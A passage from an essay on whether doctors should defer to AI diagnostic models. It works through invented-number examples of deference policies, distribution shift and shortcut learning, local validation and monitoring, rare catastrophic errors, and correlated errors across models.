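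Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine object on different grounds in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that AI systems, however accurate their predictions, lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But they think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

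Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, so perhaps doctors may trust opaque models in the same way. The philosopher Éloïse Boisseau rejects this inference in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), denying that experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust just because they are equally opaque. Majszak and Sartori respond in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that the analogy with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

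The argument from track record rests on the model being right more often than experts, and people often rely on instruments for the same reason. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of calculators, which many people use instead of doing the sum themselves. But a calculator gets practically every sum right. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone still has to notice the 10% it gets wrong. The model's lack of understanding could matter here, since a human expert who understands a subject can often tell when a question falls outside it.

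### A disagreement in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice between preemption and total evidence matters. A patient has one of two diseases, which are equally likely beforehand. The model picks the right one 90% of the time and the doctor 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong.

| Per 10,000 cases (invented numbers) | Model right | Model wrong |
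|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 7,200 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 1,800 | 200 |

The model and the doctor disagree in 2,600 cases, and the model is right in 1,800 of them, or 69%. So even a model that makes half as many errors as the doctor is wrong in almost a third of their disagreements.

Now suppose that the doctor is 97% sure in this case, and that the doctor's confidence is reliable, so diagnoses made with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. The doctor's evidence then favours the doctor's diagnosis by 97 to 3, and the model's output favours the other by 90 to 10. Because the errors are independent and the diseases equally likely, the odds can be multiplied, which gives 97 × 10 to 3 × 90, or 970 to 270, in the doctor's favour. The model is right in only 22% of such cases. Under these assumptions, the doctor should override the model whenever the doctor's reliable confidence is above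 90%, the model's own accuracy.

To compare whole policies, suppose the doctor is 97% sure in half of all cases and 63% sure in the other half, an average of 80%. In the confident half, the doctor and the model disagree in 620 cases, and the doctor is right in 485 of them.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Correct diagnoses per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor | 8,000 |
| Always follow the model | 9,000 |
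| Follow the model unless the doctor is 97% sure | 9,350 |

The claim that weighing one's own reasons lowers accuracy is therefore false in this example, where weighing them is 3.5 percentage points more accurate than complete deference. If the doctor were 80% sure of every case, weighing them would make no difference, because the model would be more likely to be right in every disagreement. The result also fits the idea of a hybrid authority, since the doctor and model together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, however, argue from understanding rather than accuracy.

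Lange's rule does less well here than its "total evidence" label suggests. If the doctor's confidence comes from the same scan the model used, there is no new evidence, and the rule appears to recommend deference, which gives 9,000. One could read the condition about a comparably reliable human as covering a doctor who is right 97% of the time on such cases. But Lange doesn't say this explicitly, and applying that reading requires a record of how often the doctor's confident diagnoses are right.

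The assumption that the two diseases are equally likely also matters. Suppose the model and the doctor must decide whether a patient is sick or healthy, and 10% of patients are sick. Suppose also that each is as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. The model is still right in 69% of disagreements overall, but it is right only 20% of the time when it alone flags the patient as sick, and 95% of the time when only the doctor does.

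### Misplaced confidence and shared errors

Doctors' confidence is often less reliable than in the example. Suppose the doctor feels 97% sure in half of the cases but is right in only 85% of those, and in 75% of the rest. The average is still 80%. When the doctor feels 97% sure and disagrees with the model, the model is now right 61% of the time. A doctor who overrides it every time this happens lowers the total to 8,750, which is worse than always following the model. Preemption is the better policy for this doctor, but the doctor can't know this without checking past cases.

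The model's errors are also unlikely to be independent of the doctors' errors. A blurred scan is hard for both to read, and a model that learned from doctors' labels may have learned their mistakes too. The next table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 80% and changes only the number of cases that both get wrong.

| Both wrong, per 10,000 (invented numbers) | Disagreements | Model right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
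|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (independent errors) | 2,600 | 69% | 97% |
| 600 | 1,800 | 78% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 89% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring to the model when it and the doctor disagree. The model always has 1,000 more correct answers than the doctor, and as disagreements become fewer, that lead becomes a larger share of them. But shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the last row, one in nine of the diagnoses that the doctor and the model agree on is wrong, and a rule that applies only to disagreements can't detect any of these errors.

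Shared errors can also make the 22% figure wrong, because it assumes the model is only 90% accurate on the cases where the doctor is 97% sure. If the doctor is sure because those cases are easy, the model probably does better on them too. Suppose it is right in 99% of them and 81% of the rest, which again averages 90%. When the doctor is sure and the model disagrees, the model is then right 75% of the time, so the doctor would be wrong to override it, even though the doctor's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

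How much weight the doctor's confidence deserves therefore depends on its source. If it comes from a fact that the model lacks, like the broken leg, there is no reason to expect the model to be more accurate than usual on the case, and the confidence deserves full weight. It deserves much less if it comes from a clear scan that the model also has. To find out how much less, a hospital would have to look at past disagreements in which its doctors felt this sure and count how often the doctor or the model was right. This is essentially Meehl's test, with the model in place of the table. Without such a count, a doctor who has no information beyond the model's inputs is probably better off deferring, provided the new case resembles the test cases and the two possible errors are about equally harmful.

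Laws and guidelines on AI don't usually cover when people should defer to a system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, review several that require people to be able to override a system, including the European Union's AI Act. They object that these provisions don't specify when people should do so, so a doctor who dislikes algorithms could override a reliable one.

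### Asking a second doctor

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a different way to settle disagreements. Under their "rule of disagreement", which Pozzi and colleagues discuss, another physician gives a second opinion when an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a model can't do as equals.

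The rule also improves accuracy in the invented example with independent errors. If the second doctor is also right 80% of the time, independently of the other two, and has the final say, correct diagnoses rise from 9,000 to 9,280. The hospital needs the second doctor in only 26% of cases. But to do better than following the model, the second doctor has to be right in more than 69% of the disagreements. A colleague with similar training may fall short of this, because they may make similar mistakes to the first doctor, who was right in only 31% of the disagreements. In the London study, the pairs of readers who settled such disputes sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

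Pozzi and colleagues illustrate two further objections with an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at the emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease, which makes blood thinners risky. An AI system recommends a full dose. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding. One objection is that a second opinion would take time, and a clot has to be treated promptly. The other is that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment, adding to the disagreement.

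Pozzi and colleagues also conclude more broadly that people shouldn't always try to settle a disagreement by deciding who has authority. Dr. Parker, for example, might respond to the system's output by choosing a short course of blood thinners, which is neither of the original proposals. Under the philosopher Arnon Keren's strict definition of authority, an authority's word is a reason to disregard one's other evidence. Pozzi and colleagues think a model's output should rarely be treated as such a reason in medicine.

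The case is a weaker objection to the argument from track record than it looks, because the hypothetical system performs only about as well as clinicians, and the argument gives no reason to defer to a system that isn't better. But the case also shows a limit that would remain if the system were far better. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. A scan can show whether there is a clot, but guidelines leave the choice of treatment for a patient like this one to the physician's discretion. That choice depends partly on how much risk of bleeding the patient is willing to accept, which can't be determined from a model's record of correct diagnoses.

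## When the cases in use differ from the cases in the test

The argument from track record assumes that the case at hand is of the same kind as the test cases. For cases from the same source, a held-out score carries a mathematical guarantee. If a hospital picks 5,000 test cases at random from some source, and the developers used none of them in training, there is at least a 95% chance that the model's accuracy on the test is within two percentage points of its accuracy on all cases from that source. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality and applies to any model, however opaque.

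*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model's held-out score as a contract about average performance on future cases from the training distribution. The contract doesn't cover cases from elsewhere, such as a hospital in another city with different patients and scanners.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what the model receives, such as a scan, and y the right answer. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of distribution shift:

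- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. A clinic sees older patients or blurrier scans, but a scan that looks a certain way is as likely as before to mean disease.
- **Prevalence shift:** P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. The disease becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs. P(y | x) then changes too, but in a way that the formula for positive predictive value can correct.
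- **Concept shift:** P(y | x) changes in some other way, so the same input calls for a different answer. In lending, a recession can do this by changing which applicants repay.

When a model moves from one hospital to another, several things often change at once. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) compared chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to move. The labelling standards also differed, because the software for Mount Sinai counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

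### How a lead can reverse

A change in the mix of cases, called covariate shift, can by itself make a model that outscored experts on the test perform worse than them in use. In this example with invented numbers, the model is excellent on common cases and poor on unusual ones, while the experts are fairly good on both.

| Accuracy (invented numbers) | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 98% | 92% |
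| Unusual cases | 60% | 88% |
| Test set, 5% unusual | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| Referral hospital, 40% unusual | 82.8% | 90.4% |

The model and the experts are the same in the last two rows. The model leads the experts by 6 points on common cases and trails them by 28 on unusual ones, so its overall lead disappears once unusual cases make up more than about 18% of the total.

A hospital could do this calculation itself if the testers reported accuracy separately for the two kinds of cases. The testers would have to know which cases count as unusual and have enough of them. A test of 1,000 cases with this mix has only 50 unusual ones, so the true accuracy behind the measured 60% could easily be anything from 46% to 74%.

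### Shortcuts

Models can also get the right answer for a reason that holds only where the developers collected the data. Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test from those two hospitals.

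The gap between 0.931 and 0.815 arose mostly because recognising the source hospital had raised the pooled score, not because the model read X-rays worse in Indiana. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital is no help, the model's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The pooled score had therefore overstated how well the model read X-rays even at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

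Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the internal rise is hard to explain unless the model was using the difference in rates as a shortcut.

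Early COVID models had an even worse version of this problem. Their developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network this way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, and it lost half of its predictive performance on outside images. Swapping the left/right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and a healthy patient's changed the network's outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size. To test whether concept shift could explain the loss, DeGrave and colleagues counted outside images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID, but the loss remained.

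Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives the typical example of chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung itself could score well at every hospital. But Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no drain yet.

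### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which shortcuts in the data alone would not explain. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers that set some of their starting values, and performed almost equally well on the standard test. On photographs from a type of camera absent from training, their AUCs varied significantly more. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

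D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases where many different models could fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and chance determines which one training produces. A hospital that gets good results from a model at its own site therefore can't assume that a retrained version will work equally well there, even if the vendor gets the same held-out score.

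Language models show a similar pattern, although they differ from one another in more than their random numbers. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), seven models did about equally well on tidy written cases, and five of them scored 97.5%. When the same cases included emotional language, contradictions and events out of order, as real patients' accounts do, their performance diverged sharply, and the models' scores on the tidy cases didn't predict which would still do well.

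### How much current models still lose

Zech and DeGrave's teams used networks that are small by today's standards. Pathologists can now use foundation models, large networks that learn from huge collections of tissue images and that developers then adapt to particular tasks. These models still pick up on which hospital an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found, for each tissue image, the 50 others that a model represented most similarly. For nine of ten models, those 50 were more likely to share the image's medical centre than its cancer type.

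A model might represent which hospital an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested this by training classifiers on top of six foundation models while gradually strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis. Accuracy generally fell on test images without the link. A standard statistical correction for hospital differences made the results worse in 34 of 48 configurations. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training made every model tested more robust to differences between centres.

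Carretero and colleagues created their correlations artificially, so their results show that the models are vulnerable but don't measure how much accuracy hospitals typically lose. The losses in ordinary outside tests are often modest. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that all six models did worse on outside data, usually by a little. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of sensitivity in real-world use at 7–8% for systems that detect bleeding in the brain. A lung cancer model in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* had an overall AUC of 0.870 on outside data, matching its internal results, but only 0.772 and 0.808 at two of the sites.

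A classifier's AUC can stay nearly stable while its sensitivity falls sharply, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs, at the threshold chosen on NIH data, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one of 121 cases). In Hanoi the average AUC rose, probably because the labels there were cleaner.

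The errors can also go the other way. The chest X-ray models in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) typically kept their sensitivity at new sites but lost specificity, in some cases flagging nearly everyone. So a hospital can't protect itself by assuming that an imported model will err in a particular direction.

For language models that pass medical exams, the question format may matter as much as the hospital, because patients don't come with four options to choose from. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave fourteen current models the same questions with and without the answer choices, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, though some of that drop is just the loss of lucky guesses.

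### What unlabelled cases can show

A hospital that is considering a model has plenty of its own scans but usually lacks a checked answer for each. The best-known result on what it can infer comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues' *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a model from a given class of models, it states that:

error in use ≤ error on the test source + ½d + λ

The term ½d measures how different the two sets of inputs are. It is the largest gap, across all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the test source and how often they disagree in the new setting. The hospital can estimate ½d without any answers. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class could achieve on the two sources. It is large if the same scan means different things in the two places. Nobody can measure λ without answers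 from the new hospital.

The bound is also often too loose to be useful. Networks like those of Zech and colleagues can distinguish NIH images from Mount Sinai images almost perfectly, so ½d is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate up to 100%.

Other methods give more precise estimates but need stronger assumptions. Suppose a model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in its test, and it flags 26% of patients at a new clinic (invented numbers). If only the prevalence of the disease has changed since the test, 20% of these patients must have the disease, and 69% of the alarms are true. But the model would also flag 26% of patients if only 10% had the disease and a new scanner had cut specificity to 81%, and then only about 35% of the alarms would be true. Someone who sees only the flags can't tell which situation the clinic is in.

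Under pure covariate shift, evaluators can reweight the old test cases to match the new mix, provided the test included some cases of every kind. In *When Validation Fails* (2025), a blood pressure model did worse at other hospitals than predicting the average for everyone. Reweighting helped little and left the model worse than that baseline, while recalibration made it barely better than the baseline. Averaging the model's stated confidence also works only if that confidence remains reliable under shift.

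### Local validation and monitoring

In local validation, a hospital runs the model on its own recent cases and scores it against a reference standard before anyone relies on it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises doing this even for products with the CE mark required for sale in Europe. A model can do much worse in an outside test than its developer reported, as Epic's sepsis alert did.

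Local validation catches all three kinds of shift, as well as the threshold failures at Stanford, but it works less well for rare diseases. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a screening centre needs almost 17,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers, and even then an estimated sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

Local cases can also improve the model. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, found that a hospital with very little data should use the outside model as it is, one with more should refit it, and one with plenty gains nothing from outside data. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that an imported language model had an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.823 for a much simpler model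 trained locally. After local training, the language model's AUC rose to 0.861.

A validation result can go out of date. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another set that was collected at the same institution over a period that ran almost a year longer. Hospitals therefore also need to monitor models in use, which involves a trade-off between how early a warning comes and how informative it is.

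Tracking the inputs, such as patients' ages or image brightness, can reveal a new scanner within days, but not whether the model is making more mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues found that the regions their models relied on shifted between hospitals, but that a shift alone didn't indicate less reliable decisions. Tracking how often the model raises an alarm is almost as quick and more closely tied to the model's mistakes. It would probably have exposed the Stanford failure, since a model that finds one case in 121 raises very few correct alarms. But it would miss any change in which extra false alarms replace lost true ones.

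Tracking outcomes is the only direct way to measure errors, but it is slow. Suppose a centre sees ten cancers a month and the model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% (invented numbers). The centre needs roughly 70 cancers, or seven months, to have a good chance of telling the drop from bad luck. It also has to wait for the missed cancers to be discovered, which in screening can take a year or more, because doctors don't biopsy a woman whom everyone has cleared.

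### Experts on unfamiliar cases

Experts also do worse on unfamiliar cases, so a fall in a model's accuracy is not by itself a reason to ignore it. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* notes that AI may be less sensitive on small or atypical strokes and on scans blurred by movement, but that expert readers find these difficult too. In the reversal example, the experts lose only 4 points on unusual cases. If their accuracy dropped to 50% instead, the model would be ahead on both kinds of cases and would keep its lead whatever the mix.

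A model's score may also fall at a new hospital because the patients there are harder to diagnose. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations by looking at outside patients who resemble those in the development data. This can change the conclusion about whether the model has failed.

Most of the outside tests described here measured only the model's accuracy. They show that it fell, but not whether the local doctors would have done better on the same patients. Experts may have an advantage when the change is obvious, since a radiologist will notice at once if an image has inverted colours. That advantage is less clear when the change is subtle, such as a gradual rise in how common a disease is.

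A hospital can make the comparison during local validation, since it already has its doctors' original reports on the same cases. But it needs an independent answer key, because a key taken from radiologists' reports, like the NIH labels, would favour the doctors who wrote them. The narrower key in the London screening study also favoured the original readers.

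## Rare errors with very high costs

The argument from track record also assumes that either mistake would do equal harm. If that is false, a model can make fewer errors than the experts and still do more damage, even on cases exactly like those in the test. For example, a model could make half as many errors as the experts but six times as many catastrophic ones.

| Per 10,000 cases (invented numbers) | Model | Experts |
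|---|---|---|
| All errors | 200 | 400 |
| Ordinary errors | 170 | 395 |
| Catastrophic errors | 30 | 5 |
| Total cost, if a catastrophe costs as much as 100 ordinary errors | 3,170 | 895 |

The general formula multiplies the rate of each kind of error by its cost and adds up the results:

expected cost per case = (rate of ordinary errors × their cost) + (rate of catastrophes × their cost)

The expected harm per case is 0.017 × 1 + 0.003 × 100 = 0.317 for the model and 0.0395 × 1 + 0.0005 × 100, or about 0.09, for the experts. The factor of 100 is a value judgement, but the experts do less harm overall with any factor above 9, because in 10,000 cases they make 225 more ordinary errors than the model and 25 fewer catastrophic ones.

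Decision-curve analysis applies the same idea to models that raise alarms. If doctors act on any risk above a threshold t, they are treating one missed case as being as bad as (1 − t)/t false alarms. The net benefit of a model tested on N patients is then:

net benefit = true alarms/N − (false alarms/N) × t/(1 − t)

At the 10% threshold, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. Operating on all 894 women would give 0.428. Compared with that policy, using ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation but misses 20 cancers. The 10% threshold counts one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so avoiding 296 operations offsets about 33 missed cancers, more than the 20 ADNEX misses. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds. But net benefit gives every missed cancer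 the same weight, so it can't distinguish a model that misses slow-growing tumours from one that misses aggressive ones.

In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, Plesner and colleagues set an AI tool to about the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%, so the two missed similar numbers of abnormal X-rays (AuntMinnie, *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*). The AI's rate of critical misses was still twice as high, at 2.2% against 1.1% (HCPLive, *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*). Plesner's explanation is that radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account and the AI doesn't. But Plesner also said, in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, that at a more cautious threshold the AI could have handled over 20% of all the X-rays without a radiologist, with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice.

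### Why tests rarely reveal catastrophes

Most comparisons of models with doctors are too small to detect a difference in how often they make catastrophic errors. A model that makes a catastrophic error in 0.3% of cases has a 40% chance of making none in a test of 304 cases, the size of SDBench.

Even when a study finds a few dangerous errors, they are weak evidence of whether a model makes more of them than experts do. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, compared ward records for 256 poisoning patients by senior physicians and two language models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. Blinded emergency physicians gave DeepSeek's records a slightly higher average score than the senior physicians' records. But they judged that errors in eight of DeepSeek's records could have caused permanent harm or worse, compared with five of GPT-5.1's and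 two of the senior physicians'. Zhu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a P value of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain the difference.

If a test finds no catastrophes at all, a simple rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

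(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have had, or read about, a run of operations without complications.

To show that a model's catastrophe rate is below the experts' 0.05% in the example, a hospital would need about 6,000 cases without a catastrophe. If one occurred, it would need about 9,500 cases in total. Even a model with a true rate of 0.01%, one-fifth of the experts' rate, has a 45% chance of failing the 6,000-case test by causing at least one catastrophe.

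Testers need far fewer patients to check for dangers they already know about, because they can collect cases deliberately. Suppose a deadly condition affects one patient in 1,000, and a model misses none of 300 confirmed cases (invented numbers). Its miss rate for that condition is then below about 1%, and these misses affect fewer than one in 100,000 patients overall. A hospital that tested the model on consecutive patients instead would need about 300,000 of them to include 300 such cases. Testers could choose conditions from the list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses in Brodeur and colleagues' study, but they would need far more than 18 cases. This method can't detect dangers that nobody has listed.

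### What engineers learned about very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago, with far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

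Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a program handles one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to about 16 months. Diagnostic models are closer to this exception than to flight software, because a hospital can quickly run one on years of stored scans. Establishing the right answer for each scan is slower, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking a program's output often takes longer than producing it.

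In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect record says about the future. For an observer with no prior information about a program's reliability, they derived:

chance of no failure for a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same formula, a model that has handled 6,000 cases without a catastrophe has a 14% chance of at least one in the next 1,000. A stronger conclusion requires good reasons to trust the system before testing it, such as a simple design or experience with very similar systems. Large neural networks are not simple, and D'Amour and colleagues' retrained models show that even near-identical models can behave differently.

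Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Estimating a fleet death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

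Kalra and Paddock treat the miles driven as the only evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, an engineer who worked on a later analysis calls this unrealistic, because nobody would build an autonomous car without other reasons to think it safe. The later analysis combines those reasons with the test miles. Even then, strong safety claims are hard to prove, and the conclusion depends heavily on how much confidence one can justify before testing.

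Newer methods are designed to forecast rare failures of language models from small tests. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers can estimate the probability of a bad answer to each question, even if the model usually answers well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how quickly this probability rises from the worst 1% of 1,000 test questions to the worst 0.1%, and extends the trend to the worst question in 100,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, to make a similar forecast. Its estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests closely matched the risk on the other 70%.

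These forecasts could reduce the number of test cases needed, but they assume that the questions asked in real use resemble the test questions. The 2025 paper also notes that its results can be sensitive to which questions are in the test. A trend across ordinary pneumonia cases does not reveal errors on a rare disease that is missing from the test.

### Dangerous subtypes behind a good average

If a test's labels are too broad, average scores may hide a model's failures on dangerous cases even when the test includes them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and call for different care. If a model does badly on one subtype, its average for the label may barely change. They call this hidden stratification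 and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

Suppose a hypothetical test contains 1,000 cancers, of which 50 are an aggressive type. The model finds 94% of the ordinary cancers but only 40% of the aggressive ones, while radiologists find 90% of both. The model misses 87 cancers and the radiologists miss 100, so the model has higher overall sensitivity. But it misses 30 of the aggressive cancers, while the radiologists miss five.

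Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such failures. Experts can label the important subtypes before the test, which is the most direct method but is expensive and depends on knowing which subtypes matter. Testers can look for a pattern in the model's errors afterwards. Or software can group similar images without using labels, and testers can check whether one group has an unusually high error rate.

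Hospitals often break results down by what they already record, such as age, sex or scanner. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures don't always match these categories. Images can also be grouped automatically, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that this usually relies on the network's own internal representation of the images, and that training pushes networks to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to the task. If the network has discarded the feature that distinguishes a dangerous subtype, grouping by that representation won't recover it.

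### The same mistake in many institutions

Institutions that use the same model can all make the same mistake about the same person. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they argued that errors become perfectly correlated across institutions, which removes the benefit of having more than one decision-maker. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the example of someone who applies for a loan at several banks that rely on one model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. All five would reject one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but one in ten if they used the same model on the same data.

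When institutions share a model, an applicant who is wrongly rejected by one loses the chance of a different decision from another, even though the average number of wrong rejections doesn't rise. Similarly, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital could get the same wrong answer, and a faulty update could reach every hospital at once. But hospitals that share a model can also pool their error reports and find a rare failure that none of them would see often enough to notice alone.

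Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

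Larger groups of models also fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is about 2.5 times as many as pairwise correlations between models would predict, although 17 is a small number and a few of these failures could be due to mistakes in the answer key.

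*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on them together without sharing any particular flaw. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about programs written by separate teams. The objection matters for explaining why models agree, but if a hospital uses one model to check another, the check will miss an error that both make, whatever its cause.

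Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a different brand of model may add little protection. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

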